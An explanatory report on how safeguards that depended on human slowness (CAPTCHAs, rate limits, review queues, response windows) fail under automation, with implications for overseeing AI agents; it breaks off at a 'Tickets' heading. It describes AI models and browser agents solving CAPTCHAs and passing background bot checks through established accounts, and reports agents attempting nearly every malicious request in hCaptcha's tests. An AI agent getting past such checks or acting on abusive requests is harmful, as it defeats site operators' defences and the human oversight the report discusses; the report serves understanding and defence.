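# How online safeguards that relied on human slowness failed under automation, and what this means for overseeing AI agents

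## What does it mean for a safeguard to rely on human slowness?

Many safeguards on the internet work only because people are slow. A person can solve few puzzles, send few requests and write few letters in an hour, and the people who defend computer systems long expected to have hours or days to notice and deal with trouble. Programs removed those limits, first as simple scripts and more recently as AI systems that can read, write and plan. The same problem now comes up with AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. The usual plan for overseeing an agent relies on a person, who is no faster than before, to approve its actions, watch it or stop it.

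Take the sign-up form of a free email service. Someone who picks a user name, invents a password and copies a code from a phone might get through twenty forms in an hour, and hardly anyone wants more than two or three accounts anyway. So the service can give accounts away without asking who anybody is. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), describe an "implicit compact" behind such services: the users are individuals, and each of them pays indirectly by looking at advertisements. A program that submits the form thousands of times an hour breaks the compact, though the form itself works as its designers intended. The scale can be very large. Between April 2024 and April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), the company blocked about 1.6 million sign-up attempts by bots every hour. At twenty forms an hour, that is the output of 80,000 people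 typing without a break. (The figure counts only the attempts Microsoft caught.)

Automation breaks the *human-speed assumption*, which is that whoever a safeguard faces acts no faster, and in no greater volume, than a person can. Designers seldom wrote this down, and had little reason to while every visitor was a person. The assumption applies to honest users as well as attackers. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a proposal for corporate security, describes older infrastructure straining to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second, too fast for either manual oversight or review after the fact. Much of that traffic comes from AI agents doing their assigned work.

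The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the broadest version of the claim. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (May 2026), he writes that AI lets people do mental work outside their own heads and in bulk, whereas existing systems are "designed for more human paces of cognition". His evidence comes from software, where Mozilla used an AI model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. He expects AI to find loopholes in tax codes and other bodies of rules in the same way, and notes that a software company can patch in days while a country generally needs years to amend its tax law. Although this is a forecast, it seems right that slowness protects some things that nobody thinks of as having a security system. For example, an obscure tax loophole costs the treasury little as long as finding it takes a team of accountants several months.

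### Friction, hard barriers and imposed delays

This report uses two measures of pace. *Throughput* is the number of actions or items a person or system handles per unit of time. *Latency* is the time between an event and the response to it. One can improve without the other. Adding a second reviewer doubles a team's throughput, but a case that takes an hour to think through still takes an hour.

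Safeguards differ in how much they depend on an attacker being slow. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. A person trying one every five seconds would need about fourteen hours to try them all, and most people would give up. A program trying a thousand a second needs ten seconds. The PIN on its own is *friction*, protection that makes an action take more time, effort or money without making it impossible. If a lock accepts only three guesses an hour, trying every PIN takes 139 days for both the person and the program. The lock is an *imposed delay*, a wait that the system enforces on an action however fast the actor is. If a random 128-bit cryptographic key replaces the PIN, the lock hardly matters, because a program making a trillion guesses a second would need around ten billion billion years to try every key. For practical purposes, the key is a *hard barrier*, protection that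 blocks an action however often or fast anyone tries it. A missing permission is a simpler hard barrier, because there is nothing to guess.

The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in its advice to security teams, *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026). It writes that mitigations that work by making an attack tedious, such as rate limits and login codes sent by text message, are "much less effective" against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps. It recommends credentials tied to a physical device, access tokens that expire, and removing network paths instead of making them inconvenient to use. Anthropic bases this advice on what its staff have seen hold and degrade, and gives no measurements, but the PIN arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

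Imposed delays fall between the two. They slow an actor down, as friction does, but they do not get shorter when the actor speeds up. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, counts them as an advantage that defenders have over attackers, though they reduce productivity.

### Four forms of the assumption

The most visible safeguard of this kind is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, typically a picture of distorted letters that the visitor has to type out. Each new account takes a few seconds of somebody's attention, which limits how many accounts one person can open. Motoyama and colleagues propose judging such a test by comparing the market price of getting past it with the value of whatever it protects, which is more useful than asking whether anyone can get past it at all.

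A *rate limit* is a cap on how many requests one identity, such as an account or a network address, may make in a given time. Designers usually set the cap somewhat above what a busy person might want. It limits total use as long as there are about as many identities as people.

Other systems have no cap and depend on a *review queue*, a line of items that each wait for a person's decision. Magazine editors, courts and legislators' offices all work like this. Their queues stayed short because submissions took effort to write. A short story might take weeks to write and half an hour to read, so one editor could serve many writers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe such systems in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) as having "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". When a program does the writing, a submission takes longer to read than to produce.

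The last form depends on the *response window*, the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm. Organisations have staffed themselves expecting this window to be long. An alert comes in overnight, somebody reads it in the morning, and a team meets to decide what to switch off. Anthropic gives the example of companies that take two weeks to approve a change to a live system, and calls that cycle a security risk in itself.

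### When a safeguard of this kind fails

Three simple conditions say when the assumption matters. None needs more than school arithmetic, and each can fail while the others hold.

**A review queue keeps growing as long as items arrive faster than reviewers can clear them.** Suppose five reviewers each clear 50 items a day, for a total of 250. They can keep up with 200 arrivals a day. If 1,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 750 a day and reaches 22,500 after 30 working days. A legitimate submission that arrives then must wait 90 working days, or more than four months, for review. If arrivals drop back to 200 a day, the team can reduce the backlog by only 50 items a day, so it needs 450 working days to catch up.

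Reviewers can keep pace with more items without new hires by reading faster. A reviewer with 50 items in an eight-hour day has 9.6 minutes for each, while one with 200 has 2.4. A queue can therefore have no backlog even when the reviews are too rushed to be much of a safeguard.

The condition is slightly too lenient, because real submissions arrive in clumps and a backlog can build before arrivals reach the reviewers' capacity. In the simplest textbook queue model, with random arrivals and random handling times, the average number of items waiting or under review is the arrival rate divided by the spare capacity. If reviewers can handle 250 items a day, the average is four items at 200 arrivals a day and 49 at 245.

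**Abuse is profitable when the value of a success, multiplied by the success rate, exceeds the cost of an attempt.** Say an email account is worth 2 cents to a spammer and one sign-up in ten succeeds. Each attempt then brings in 0.2 cents on average. A worker who earns $2 an hour and fills in twenty forms an hour costs 10 cents per attempt, fifty times what it brings in. A program that costs a hundredth of a cent per attempt makes money at the same success rate. To make that program unprofitable by blocking alone, the email service would have to block more than 199 of every 200 attempts.

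*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* states the condition in general form. The gain must be averaged over all attempts, including failures, and the cost must include finding victims and turning access into money. The paper argues persuasively that the cost can't be treated as zero, because if sending spam cost nothing, spam would swamp all other traffic. Stolen bank passwords show why the cost of turning access into money matters. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Recruiting mules is the bottleneck, so a program that steals passwords a thousand times faster does little for a thief who is short of mules.

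**A human response works only if detecting, deciding and acting together take less time than the harm does.** This idea is older than the web. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, advised designers of physical security to work out how long responders need and how long each layer of defence would delay an intruder. In the 1990s, Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computers with the formula P > D + R, where P is how long protection holds, D is the time to detect and R is the time to react. He gives the example of a jewellery shop where an alarm detects the broken window in one second and the police arrive two minutes later. The robbers have 121 seconds, so the shop is safe only if its glass holds for longer than that. Schwartau's R includes both deciding and acting, but it helps to separate them, because a machine can often carry out a decision that a person still has to make.

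A hijacking in February 2014 shows that a safeguard can fail through slow reaction alone, even when detection is immediate. An Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot took over a flight to Rome, told ground control what he had done, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not fly before 8am on weekdays. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with this case and then looks for real timings in a public database of security incidents. Of 1,795 hacking and malware incidents, only 150 had an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Only five had an exact time for the thieves to get data out, ranging from two days to two months. Four of those five also had a time to discovery, and in all four the data was taken before the breach was discovered. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that defenders were already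 too slow well before AI sped anyone up.

Some decisions have to be made faster than any person can make them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of cutting off a computer that is already sending data to an intruder. It proposes that an accountable person decide beforehand which reversible actions a machine may take on its own, and review those actions afterwards. A human still makes the decision, but makes it before the incident, so it doesn't delay the response.

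### Speed, volume, cost and skill

Accounts of automation often call machines "faster" when they mean something other than speed. Speed is how quickly one action finishes. It is different from the volume of actions, the money or effort each one takes, and the actor's skill, which is whether it can do the task at all and how reliably.

Volume, speed and skill can change separately. A thousand people who each send one letter will swamp an office, even though none of them writes faster than before. A single fast intruder can leave defenders no time to respond while generating very little activity. A program that learns to read distorted letters has gained skill, and it would defeat a CAPTCHA even if it took as long as a person to read each image.

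Changes in skill, cost and volume are easy to confuse because one can lead to another. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, where doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Mass phishing emails are scalable, but emails that draw on research into each victim are not if a person has to do the research. If a program becomes able to do it, that gain in skill lowers the cost of each email, and attackers then send more of them.

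*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a system with several layers of defence and finds that a few more layers can offset enormous growth in the number of attacks. If each layer fails 43% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that any of five attacks gets through ten layers is about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 layers keep the chance about as low against a million attacks. Lohn calls this a "blockade" strategy because at least one layer has to stop each attack.

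In his "delay" strategy, the layers only have to slow the intruder until defenders notice. Faster attackers weaken this defence far more than a greater number of attacks does. Lohn finds that a millionfold speedup also calls for only a modest number of extra layers, but that result assumes attack and defence speed up together, so that the only effect is more attacks in the same period. Consider a system with ten layers, where defenders take as long, on average, to spot an intruder at a layer as the intruder takes to get past it. In Lohn's formula, a single attack has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through. If only the attacker becomes ten times faster, the chance rises to more than one in three, and restoring the old odds would take a hundred layers. Any defence that waits for a person to notice something has this weakness, because people will not speed up in the same way.

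## Why did CAPTCHAs stop telling people from programs?

Most of the safeguards described so far depended on human slowness without enforcing it. CAPTCHAs were meant to enforce it by requiring a little human attention for every new account.

CAPTCHAs stopped telling people from programs for two largely separate reasons. Programs became able to solve the puzzles, by about 2014 for distorted text and later for pictures. Well before then, attackers had started paying people to solve them, for as little as a tenth of a cent each.

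### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. It recorded voters' network addresses to stop anyone from voting twice. Students at Carnegie Mellon got around this with a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and the next day students at MIT wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, give this poll as their first example of why a website might need to know that a visitor is human. Another example is free email services, where programs were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute. Yahoo had started using one of the researchers' distorted-word tests to keep them out.

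The idea was a few years old by then. The computer scientist Moni Naor had sketched it in an unpublished manuscript, and the search engine AltaVista had built the first working version in the late 1990s to stop programs from registering web pages. AltaVista's puzzles only had to defeat commercial text-recognition software, and von Ahn and colleagues wanted a firmer basis for theirs.

They took cryptography as their model. Nobody has proved that factoring very large numbers is hard, but much encryption assumes it, and anyone who broke that encryption by factoring would have found a method that has eluded mathematicians. A CAPTCHA puts a problem in AI where cryptography has factoring. Their definition has two parts:

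- At least a fraction α of people pass the test with a probability greater than β.
- Anyone with a program that passes with a probability greater than η could use it to solve a hard AI problem.

"Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that people in the field agree a solution is difficult to find. The researchers accept that nobody can prove a test humans pass is impossible for every program, since they regard the human brain as a program that passes it. They also require the test's code to be public. A test that relies on a secret stock of questions doesn't qualify, because someone who obtained the questions could pass without solving anything difficult.

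Their best-known argument follows from the definition. Either nobody breaks a CAPTCHA, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody does, and AI has made progress on a useful problem. They called this a "win-win situation" and hoped it would lead security researchers, and even "otherwise malicious programmers", to advance the field. The argument works only if the underlying problem is useful, as they acknowledge, and reading distorted text plausibly is. It also assumes that breaking the test means writing a program that passes it, and the definition doesn't cover an attacker who gets a human to take the test.

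Von Ahn and colleagues expected the gap between people and programs to narrow, and noted that many AI researchers thought every hard AI problem would eventually be solved. One of their remedies was to give each visitor several puzzles. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and programs 10%. A site that admits anyone who solves at least two out of three puzzles will let in 97% of people and 3% of programs. In principle this works as long as people do better than programs, but the number of puzzles needed grows with one over the square of the gap. If programs reach 85%, a site needs about 470 puzzles to admit 95% of people and keep out 95% of programs. At 15 seconds per puzzle, a person would spend nearly two hours opening one email account.

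The other remedy was to change the puzzle. A CAPTCHA only has to resist programs for the short time a visitor takes to answer it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. If somebody writes a program next year that solves today's puzzle, the site can switch to a different one, and nothing the old puzzle protected is at risk. CAPTCHA vendors still rely on this reasoning.

### How software caught up with distorted text

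For about a decade, changing the puzzle worked well against software. For their 2010 study, Motoyama and colleagues bought a $540 program for spamming web forums. Its 2008 version could solve the standard puzzles of several major message boards, but the boards then changed their puzzles, and by 2010 the program could solve the standard puzzle of only one. The researchers also tested a solver written for reCAPTCHA, a popular service that supplies puzzles to other sites. It solved 30% of puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. reCAPTCHA then changed its puzzles again, and the developer didn't update the solver.

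Motoyama and colleagues attribute this to attackers having the harder job. With spam and viruses, attackers produce new variants and defenders have to recognise them. CAPTCHAs reverse the roles, because a website can easily produce a new kind of puzzle, while the attacker has to write software to read it. They consider a solver that costs $10,000 to write and succeeds 30% of the time. Its owner would have to use it more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per thousand puzzles. The site would probably notice before then, since a sudden change in the share of wrong answers suggests a program is at work. They conclude that "the conscientious defender has largely won the war", but add that a technological breakthrough could change this.

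Within about four years, advances in machine learning made programs much better at recognising distorted letters. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments showing that by 2014 automated tools could read them with over 99% accuracy. Because programs read the letters so well, distorting them further mainly keeps out people.

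The win-win argument deserves some credit, because programs can now read text in poor images, which is a useful ability. But von Ahn and colleagues expected attacks on CAPTCHAs to push AI forward, and mostly the reverse seems to have happened. Searles and colleagues describe general progress in computer vision that made the attacks possible.

### Paying people to pass the test

While software still struggled to solve CAPTCHAs, attackers found it simpler to pay people to solve them. A service would take a puzzle from a customer, show it to a worker and send back the answer. Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight such services for up to four months, sending each one a puzzle every five minutes from reCAPTCHA or one of 25 popular websites. The median answer took 14 seconds, well within the time most sites allowed, and seven of the eight services got 86–89% of their answers right.

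The price had fallen quickly. The earliest advertisement the researchers found, from 2006, led to bids equivalent to about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 customers commonly paid $1 or $2 per thousand, and some workers received only 50 cents, which comes to 18 cents an hour at ten seconds a puzzle. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers submitted images that asked for the current time in 14 languages. Most workers typed the question back. Of the answers that gave a recognisable time, 78% matched the time zone that covers China.

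None of these workers was unusually fast, but the largest service could solve at least 27 puzzles a second because, by the researchers' estimate, at least 400 to 500 people were working for it at once. At that rate, working around the clock, they would have solved more than two million puzzles a day. The CAPTCHAs correctly detected a human every time, but they failed as a safeguard because they depended on each person solving puzzles only for their own account.

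Hired workers could also adapt to new kinds of puzzles, which the software of the time could not. The researchers adapted a test in which people pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Over twelve days, workers at the most expensive service solved an average of 40% of the adapted puzzles, and they improved during that time. The next best service managed 20%, and most of the others under 7%, so changing the puzzle did hinder human solvers somewhat. But about six weeks after Microsoft put the original cat-and-dog test on one of its sites, DeCaptcher, one of the cheaper services, started selling answers to it at double its usual price.

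The win-win argument has no place for this outcome. Attackers got their accounts, and nobody solved an AI problem.

Observers disagreed about whether CAPTCHAs were still useful once people could be paid to solve them. Krebs on Security (2012), a site that reports on computer crime, called them ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about research on the solving industry, presents the more forgiving view that CAPTCHAs add friction to an attacker's business and so reduce the need for heavier defences, which cost more and bother more legitimate users. Both views can be right, for different sites. A puzzle that costs a tenth of a cent to solve does little to protect an email account worth 2 cents, but it deters a spammer who earns a twentieth of a cent per comment.

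### How people and bots compare

By the 2020s many sites had replaced distorted text with other tasks, such as selecting photographs, sliding a jigsaw piece into place or turning a picture of an animal the right way up. Searles and colleagues visited the 200 most popular websites and found no CAPTCHA on 80 of them and Google's reCAPTCHA on 68. reCAPTCHA first asks the user to click a box and may then show a grid of pictures.

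Searles and colleagues then recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The table compares these people's results with figures for bots from earlier papers, so the people and the bots didn't face the same puzzles under the same conditions.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
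|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (click) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA (pictures) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha (pictures) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest (slider) | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose (rotating or choosing an image) | 18–42 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Searles and colleagues go a little too far in saying that these results suggest bots can beat people on both time and accuracy for all of these types. There are no bot results for Arkose, and bots and people are nearly tied on reCAPTCHA's pictures.

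Some of the human accuracy figures are also easy to misread. The figure for distorted text is the rate at which participants agreed with one another, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. The 71–85% for clicking matches the share of participants whom Google let through without showing them pictures, so it probably doesn't mean that up to 29% of people failed to click a box. Still, a CAPTCHA only works if bots do clearly worse than people, and they don't in any row of the table.

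The study also measured the burden on honest users. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, though these were paid online workers, who may quit sooner than someone who wants an account. Solving times rose with age for almost every type of puzzle. On hCaptcha's difficult setting, the fitted trend was an increase of about 0.28 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 14 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Vendors who make a puzzle harder for programs often make it harder for these people as well.

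### General-purpose solvers

Until recently, vendors could respond to a successful solver by introducing a new type of picture puzzle. A program trained to find traffic lights can't turn animals upright, so its developer had to start again. General-purpose AI models threaten this advantage because they can attempt puzzles they weren't trained on.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver called Halligan, built on a model that handles both images and text. Without training for particular puzzles, it solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. The researchers also placed it among the human workers at commercial solving services for 30 days, where it solved an average of 70.6% of puzzles that were new to it. According to the paper's results page, Halligan took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, which is about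 as long as a person takes.

Halligan's 60.7% success rate is lower than most of the human figures in the table, but an attacker can try again. If every puzzle were equally hard, an attacker would succeed within two attempts 85% of the time. More than a quarter of Halligan's failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels out of place or a count that was off by one. Better models may well avoid many of these errors.

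*COGNITION* (2025) tested seven models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA. The models easily solved most of the types that only ask the solver to recognise something, but some other types remained hard for them. Vendors have increasingly turned to puzzles that ask how the objects in a picture relate to one another, and researchers have started building solvers for these too. *VIPER Strike* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one meant to work across many designs.

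*HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark published in June by Song, Su and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed results on where models still fail. It tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA, which they had to solve by operating a simulated web page. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with an average of 90%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 70%. Four of the eight models transcribed distorted text correctly every time. The hardest task was clicking a series of icons in the right order, on which even Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56%.

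For eight of the ten types, Song and colleagues then counted a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags was consistent with actually solving the puzzle. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6's score on those eight types fell from 88% to 23.8%, and its score for moving a slider into position fell from 98% to 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of puzzles, but it comes from a simulation whose rules the researchers wrote. The main results also don't include pass rates for people under the same rules, so it's hard to say how many real visitors a site would turn away by adopting them. All three leading models had successors by the end of 2026, so the scores are probably too low for current systems. Models could also learn to move a pointer convincingly, as they learned to read.

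A later study, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a good part of the earlier weakness lay in the software around the model, so solvers could also improve without better models. The study tested a new solver in October on 20 types of interactive puzzle. Its first-try success rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher than that of a commercially available browser agent using the same underlying models. Exact counting, judging angles and distances, and doing things in the right order were still difficult.

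### Checks without a puzzle

Many sites now use a *background check* instead of showing most visitors a puzzle. This kind of bot test scores the visitor's browser, account and behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and by default treats anything above 0.5 as acceptable. Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, examines the browser and at most shows a box to tick.

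Sites that screen for bots now usually judge a visitor's behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites for four major bot defences. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, and two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3. The real number of protected sites is probably higher, since sites tend to put these defences on sign-up and login pages. Sites made the change partly because puzzles drive customers away, and partly because they can learn more from a whole visit than from a single answer.

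To test the defences, the researchers set up their own sites and bought answers from seven commercial solving services. They collected 100 completed attempts for each combination of service and defence, and counted an attempt as successful only if the defence's vendor accepted it.

| Defence | Type | Services that offered it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Background signals, then a picture puzzle if in doubt | 7 of 7 | 100% |
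| hCaptcha, easy | Puzzle | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | Puzzle | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| Turnstile | Background check | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Background check | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

The services passed the puzzle-based defences every time, except for one that passed hCaptcha's hard setting only 58% of the time. Background checks did not reliably stop them either. The services' average against reCAPTCHA v3 was low, but Turnstile, which is also a background check, stopped none of the services that offered to solve it. Ousat and colleagues think reCAPTCHA v3 did better because it scores the visit itself. An answer that a solving service produces elsewhere carries little of the history that the score depends on.

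The services charged little, from 10 cents to $5 per thousand puzzles, so solving 100,000 would cost between $10 and $500. At the 2010 prices that Motoyama and colleagues found, $1 to $20 per thousand, the same number would have cost between $100 and $2,000. One person taking 15 seconds per puzzle would need about 417 hours to solve them all. If each puzzle protects an email account worth 2 cents, an attacker could spend $500 on solving them and sell the accounts for $2,000.

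The 23% average also makes reCAPTCHA v3 look stronger than it is, because attackers can choose their supplier. Three services never passed it, but the best passed 63% of the time and charged between $1.80 and $3.00 per thousand. Even if that service charges for failures, 100,000 successful passes would cost roughly $290 to $480, which is a small obstacle.

Ousat and colleagues then tested four AI agents that operate a browser themselves. They ran 20 attempts for each combination of agent, defence and condition. In the first of the four conditions, the agent used the browser that came with it. In the other three, it used an ordinary copy of Chrome with no account, with a new Google account, or with an account and browser that had a long history of normal use.

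reCAPTCHA v3 rejected all four agents under the first three conditions and gave them a score of 0.1. With the established account and browser, it accepted all four, in at least 18 of 20 attempts each. The few failures came from agents that didn't finish logging in. An established account also reversed the verdict of reCAPTCHA v2's "invisible" version for two of the four agents. It made no difference to Turnstile, which accepted one agent under every condition, rejected another under every condition, and accepted the remaining two whenever they used an ordinary copy of Chrome.

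On this evidence, reCAPTCHA v3 mostly distinguishes established Google users from everyone else. An established account often indicates a human, but an agent using one has the same history as the account's owner. Conversely, a real person with a new account and a fresh browser might score badly, though the study didn't test people.

The attacker's costs also change, from an expense for every puzzle to a single expense for an account that the check trusts. The researchers ran two of the agents with several AI models, 100 times for each pairing, and every login that an agent completed scored at least 0.9. They found that reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost per attempt.

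Those runs total about a thousand logins, all on the researchers' own test sites. They show that a trusted account can be reused, but not that it would keep its good score after 100,000 sign-ups across the web, when Google would have far more reason to notice it. How many such accounts an attacker needs depends a good deal on how much rate limits let each one do.

### Can puzzles keep up with the models?

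hCaptcha (2026), which sells both puzzles and checks that run in the background, argued in February that puzzles remain effective. It mainly claims that its puzzles have evolved "in lockstep" with AI models. It uses many kinds of puzzle at once and changes or drops any that programs start to solve more often. It expects that even after models match people on many benchmarks, they will still see things differently in ways that puzzles can exploit. It also says that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% when a site adopts its enterprise product.

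This is von Ahn and colleagues' second remedy run as a business, and some later evidence supports it. Only two of the seven services in *Broken Gates* offered to solve hCaptcha, and one of those failed 42% of the time on the hard setting. Most of the browser agents also failed unless they had special puzzle-solving features. Ousat and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' test of seven AI models, in which every model scored below 20% on six families of puzzle. Those puzzles involved precise positioning, matching several objects in order, or counting in a cluttered picture. Sun and colleagues found much the same in October, so these weaknesses have lasted for a while.

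But the other hCaptcha solving service passed the hard setting in all 100 attempts, and it charged $1.80 to $2.10 per thousand puzzles. It took 83 seconds per puzzle, which is consistent with people doing the work. If so, making the puzzles harder for AI would hardly help, because hired workers can solve any puzzle that ordinary visitors can.

Changing the puzzle also works less well against a general-purpose solver than against one trained for a single type. Halligan, for example, solved about 70% of the unfamiliar puzzles it received from the solving services. Some puzzles are already so demanding for visitors that there is little room to make them harder. In Searles and colleagues' study, hCaptcha's difficult setting had the longest median solving time of any type, and people got it right only 71% of the time.

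The 70–90% figure is hard to assess because hCaptcha doesn't say how many sites it covers or how it measured attacks. A fall in total volume could mean that attackers gave up or that they moved to less protected sites, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining attempts succeed. A large fall is still plausible, because many attacks are barely profitable and an added cost of a fifth of a cent per attempt would be enough to end them. hCaptcha lists raising attackers' costs and slowing attacks among the purposes of its puzzles, and the puzzles probably do both. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that passing a puzzle shows that a visitor is human.

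Even a test that could tell people from programs would no longer be enough for many sites. People have started to use AI agents to shop, book and fill in forms for them, and a store may want to admit a customer's agent but keep out one that is buying up stock for resale. hCaptcha already sells controls that let a site block, challenge or restrict detected agents.

Sites also can't count on agents to refuse improper requests. According to hCaptcha's *Attack Prevention* blog, agents that the company tested on 20 common kinds of abuse attempted nearly every malicious request. In *Broken Gates*, however, Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, declined to log in to any of the test sites, citing concerns about bypassing their login checks.

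## Why did rate limits and purchase limits stop holding?

Rate limits and purchase limits stopped holding because they cap what each address or account can do, and extra addresses and accounts became easy to get. Most of the caps still work as their designers intended, but people who want to exceed them use more addresses or accounts.

### Counting by identity

To enforce a rate limit, a system chooses what to treat as one identity, counts the requests from each identity over some period, and refuses or delays any beyond the cap.

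In *Epic*, a Wikimedia Phabricator page for planning rate limits, engineers at the foundation behind Wikipedia say they want separate counters for seconds and minutes, so that a program can't use up a minute's allowance in one burst. They prefer a sliding window, which always covers the last 60 seconds, to a fixed one that resets on the minute, because a fixed window lets a program send one full allowance just before the reset and another just after. They also plan to count each request according to the server time it takes, since some requests take far more than others.

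Wikimedia's plan combines three kinds of limit. The first applies to each network address and mainly protects against floods of traffic. The second applies to each user across all of Wikimedia's sites. The third applies to each user within a single application. On Wikipedia, this third limit controls "how much activity the community is expected to patrol and review", because the volunteers who check edits can read them only at a limited speed.

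None of these caps limits the total, which can be as high as the limit per identity multiplied by the number of identities. Suppose a site allows ten login attempts an hour from each address, and somebody wants to try a million passwords. With one address, this takes 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. With 100,000 addresses, it takes one hour, and no address exceeds the cap. Halving the cap only increases the time to two hours. To get back to 11 years, the site would have to allow each address one login attempt every 14 months.

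So the protection is weak when new identities are cheap, and network addresses are now very cheap. Attackers can rent *residential proxies*, which route traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Krebs on Security (2025) describes Aisuru, a network of at least 700,000 hijacked devices whose operators rent them to proxy services. At ten attempts an hour each, that many devices could try a million passwords in under nine minutes. In January 2026 Google took down another such network, IPIDEA, which affected millions of consumer devices, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). The owners may not know their devices are being used this way. The programme for Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot* (2026), a talk by a Wikimedia engineer, mentions a smart plug generating 30 GB of internet traffic.

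### Stolen passwords

Login pages often have a second limit, on the number of wrong passwords per account. This works well against someone who repeatedly guesses one person's password, but does very little against *credential stuffing*, in which attackers take user names and passwords stolen from one website and try them on another. Each account receives only one or two attempts, however many the attacker makes in total.

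Credential stuffing works because people reuse passwords. Verizon's *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* used data from infected computers and found that only 49% of the median user's passwords were distinct. If one in a thousand stolen username and password pairs works on a new site, a list of a million pairs gives an attacker access to a thousand accounts.

Akamai's *Financial Services Continues Getting Bombarded with Credential Stuffing and Web Application Attacks* (2021) reports 193 billion credential stuffing attempts worldwide in 2020, of which 3.4 billion targeted financial services. That averages about 6,100 attempts a second, and Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, could count only the attempts it saw. The total includes failed attempts, so it is a poor guide to how many accounts attackers got into. More recently, Verizon looked at the logs of services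 that handle logins for companies. Credential stuffing made up 19% of all login attempts on the median day, with 25% at large companies and 12% at small ones.

An attack on the genetic testing company 23andMe shows what a rate limit can catch and what it tends to miss. Between April and September 2023, an attacker got into customers' accounts with reused passwords. The attacker downloaded personal information directly from thousands of these accounts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated jointly with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (ICO, 2025) reports that the attack affected 155,592 UK residents.

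Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Fines 23andMe £2.3m for Data Protection Failings* reports that in July 2023 the attacker also used a program to log in to a single free account more than a million times. The ICO found that these logins, all in one day, stopped 23andMe's platform from working. A million logins spread evenly over 24 hours is nearly 12 a second, so even a crude cap on logins per account would have stopped them. But this part of the attack failed anyway. The successful part spread its attempts over many accounts, so a cap per account would have counted few attempts on each.

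The company also had time to act. It looked into a related incident in July and dismissed a claim of data theft in August as a hoax, but it didn't start a full investigation until October. One of the ICO's criticisms was that the company didn't require multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password. Requiring it would have helped more than a tighter cap, because a stolen password alone would not have been enough to log in.

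Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting software vulnerabilities has since overtaken credential theft as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual study. This change in ranking doesn't mean that credential stuffing has declined.

### Tickets

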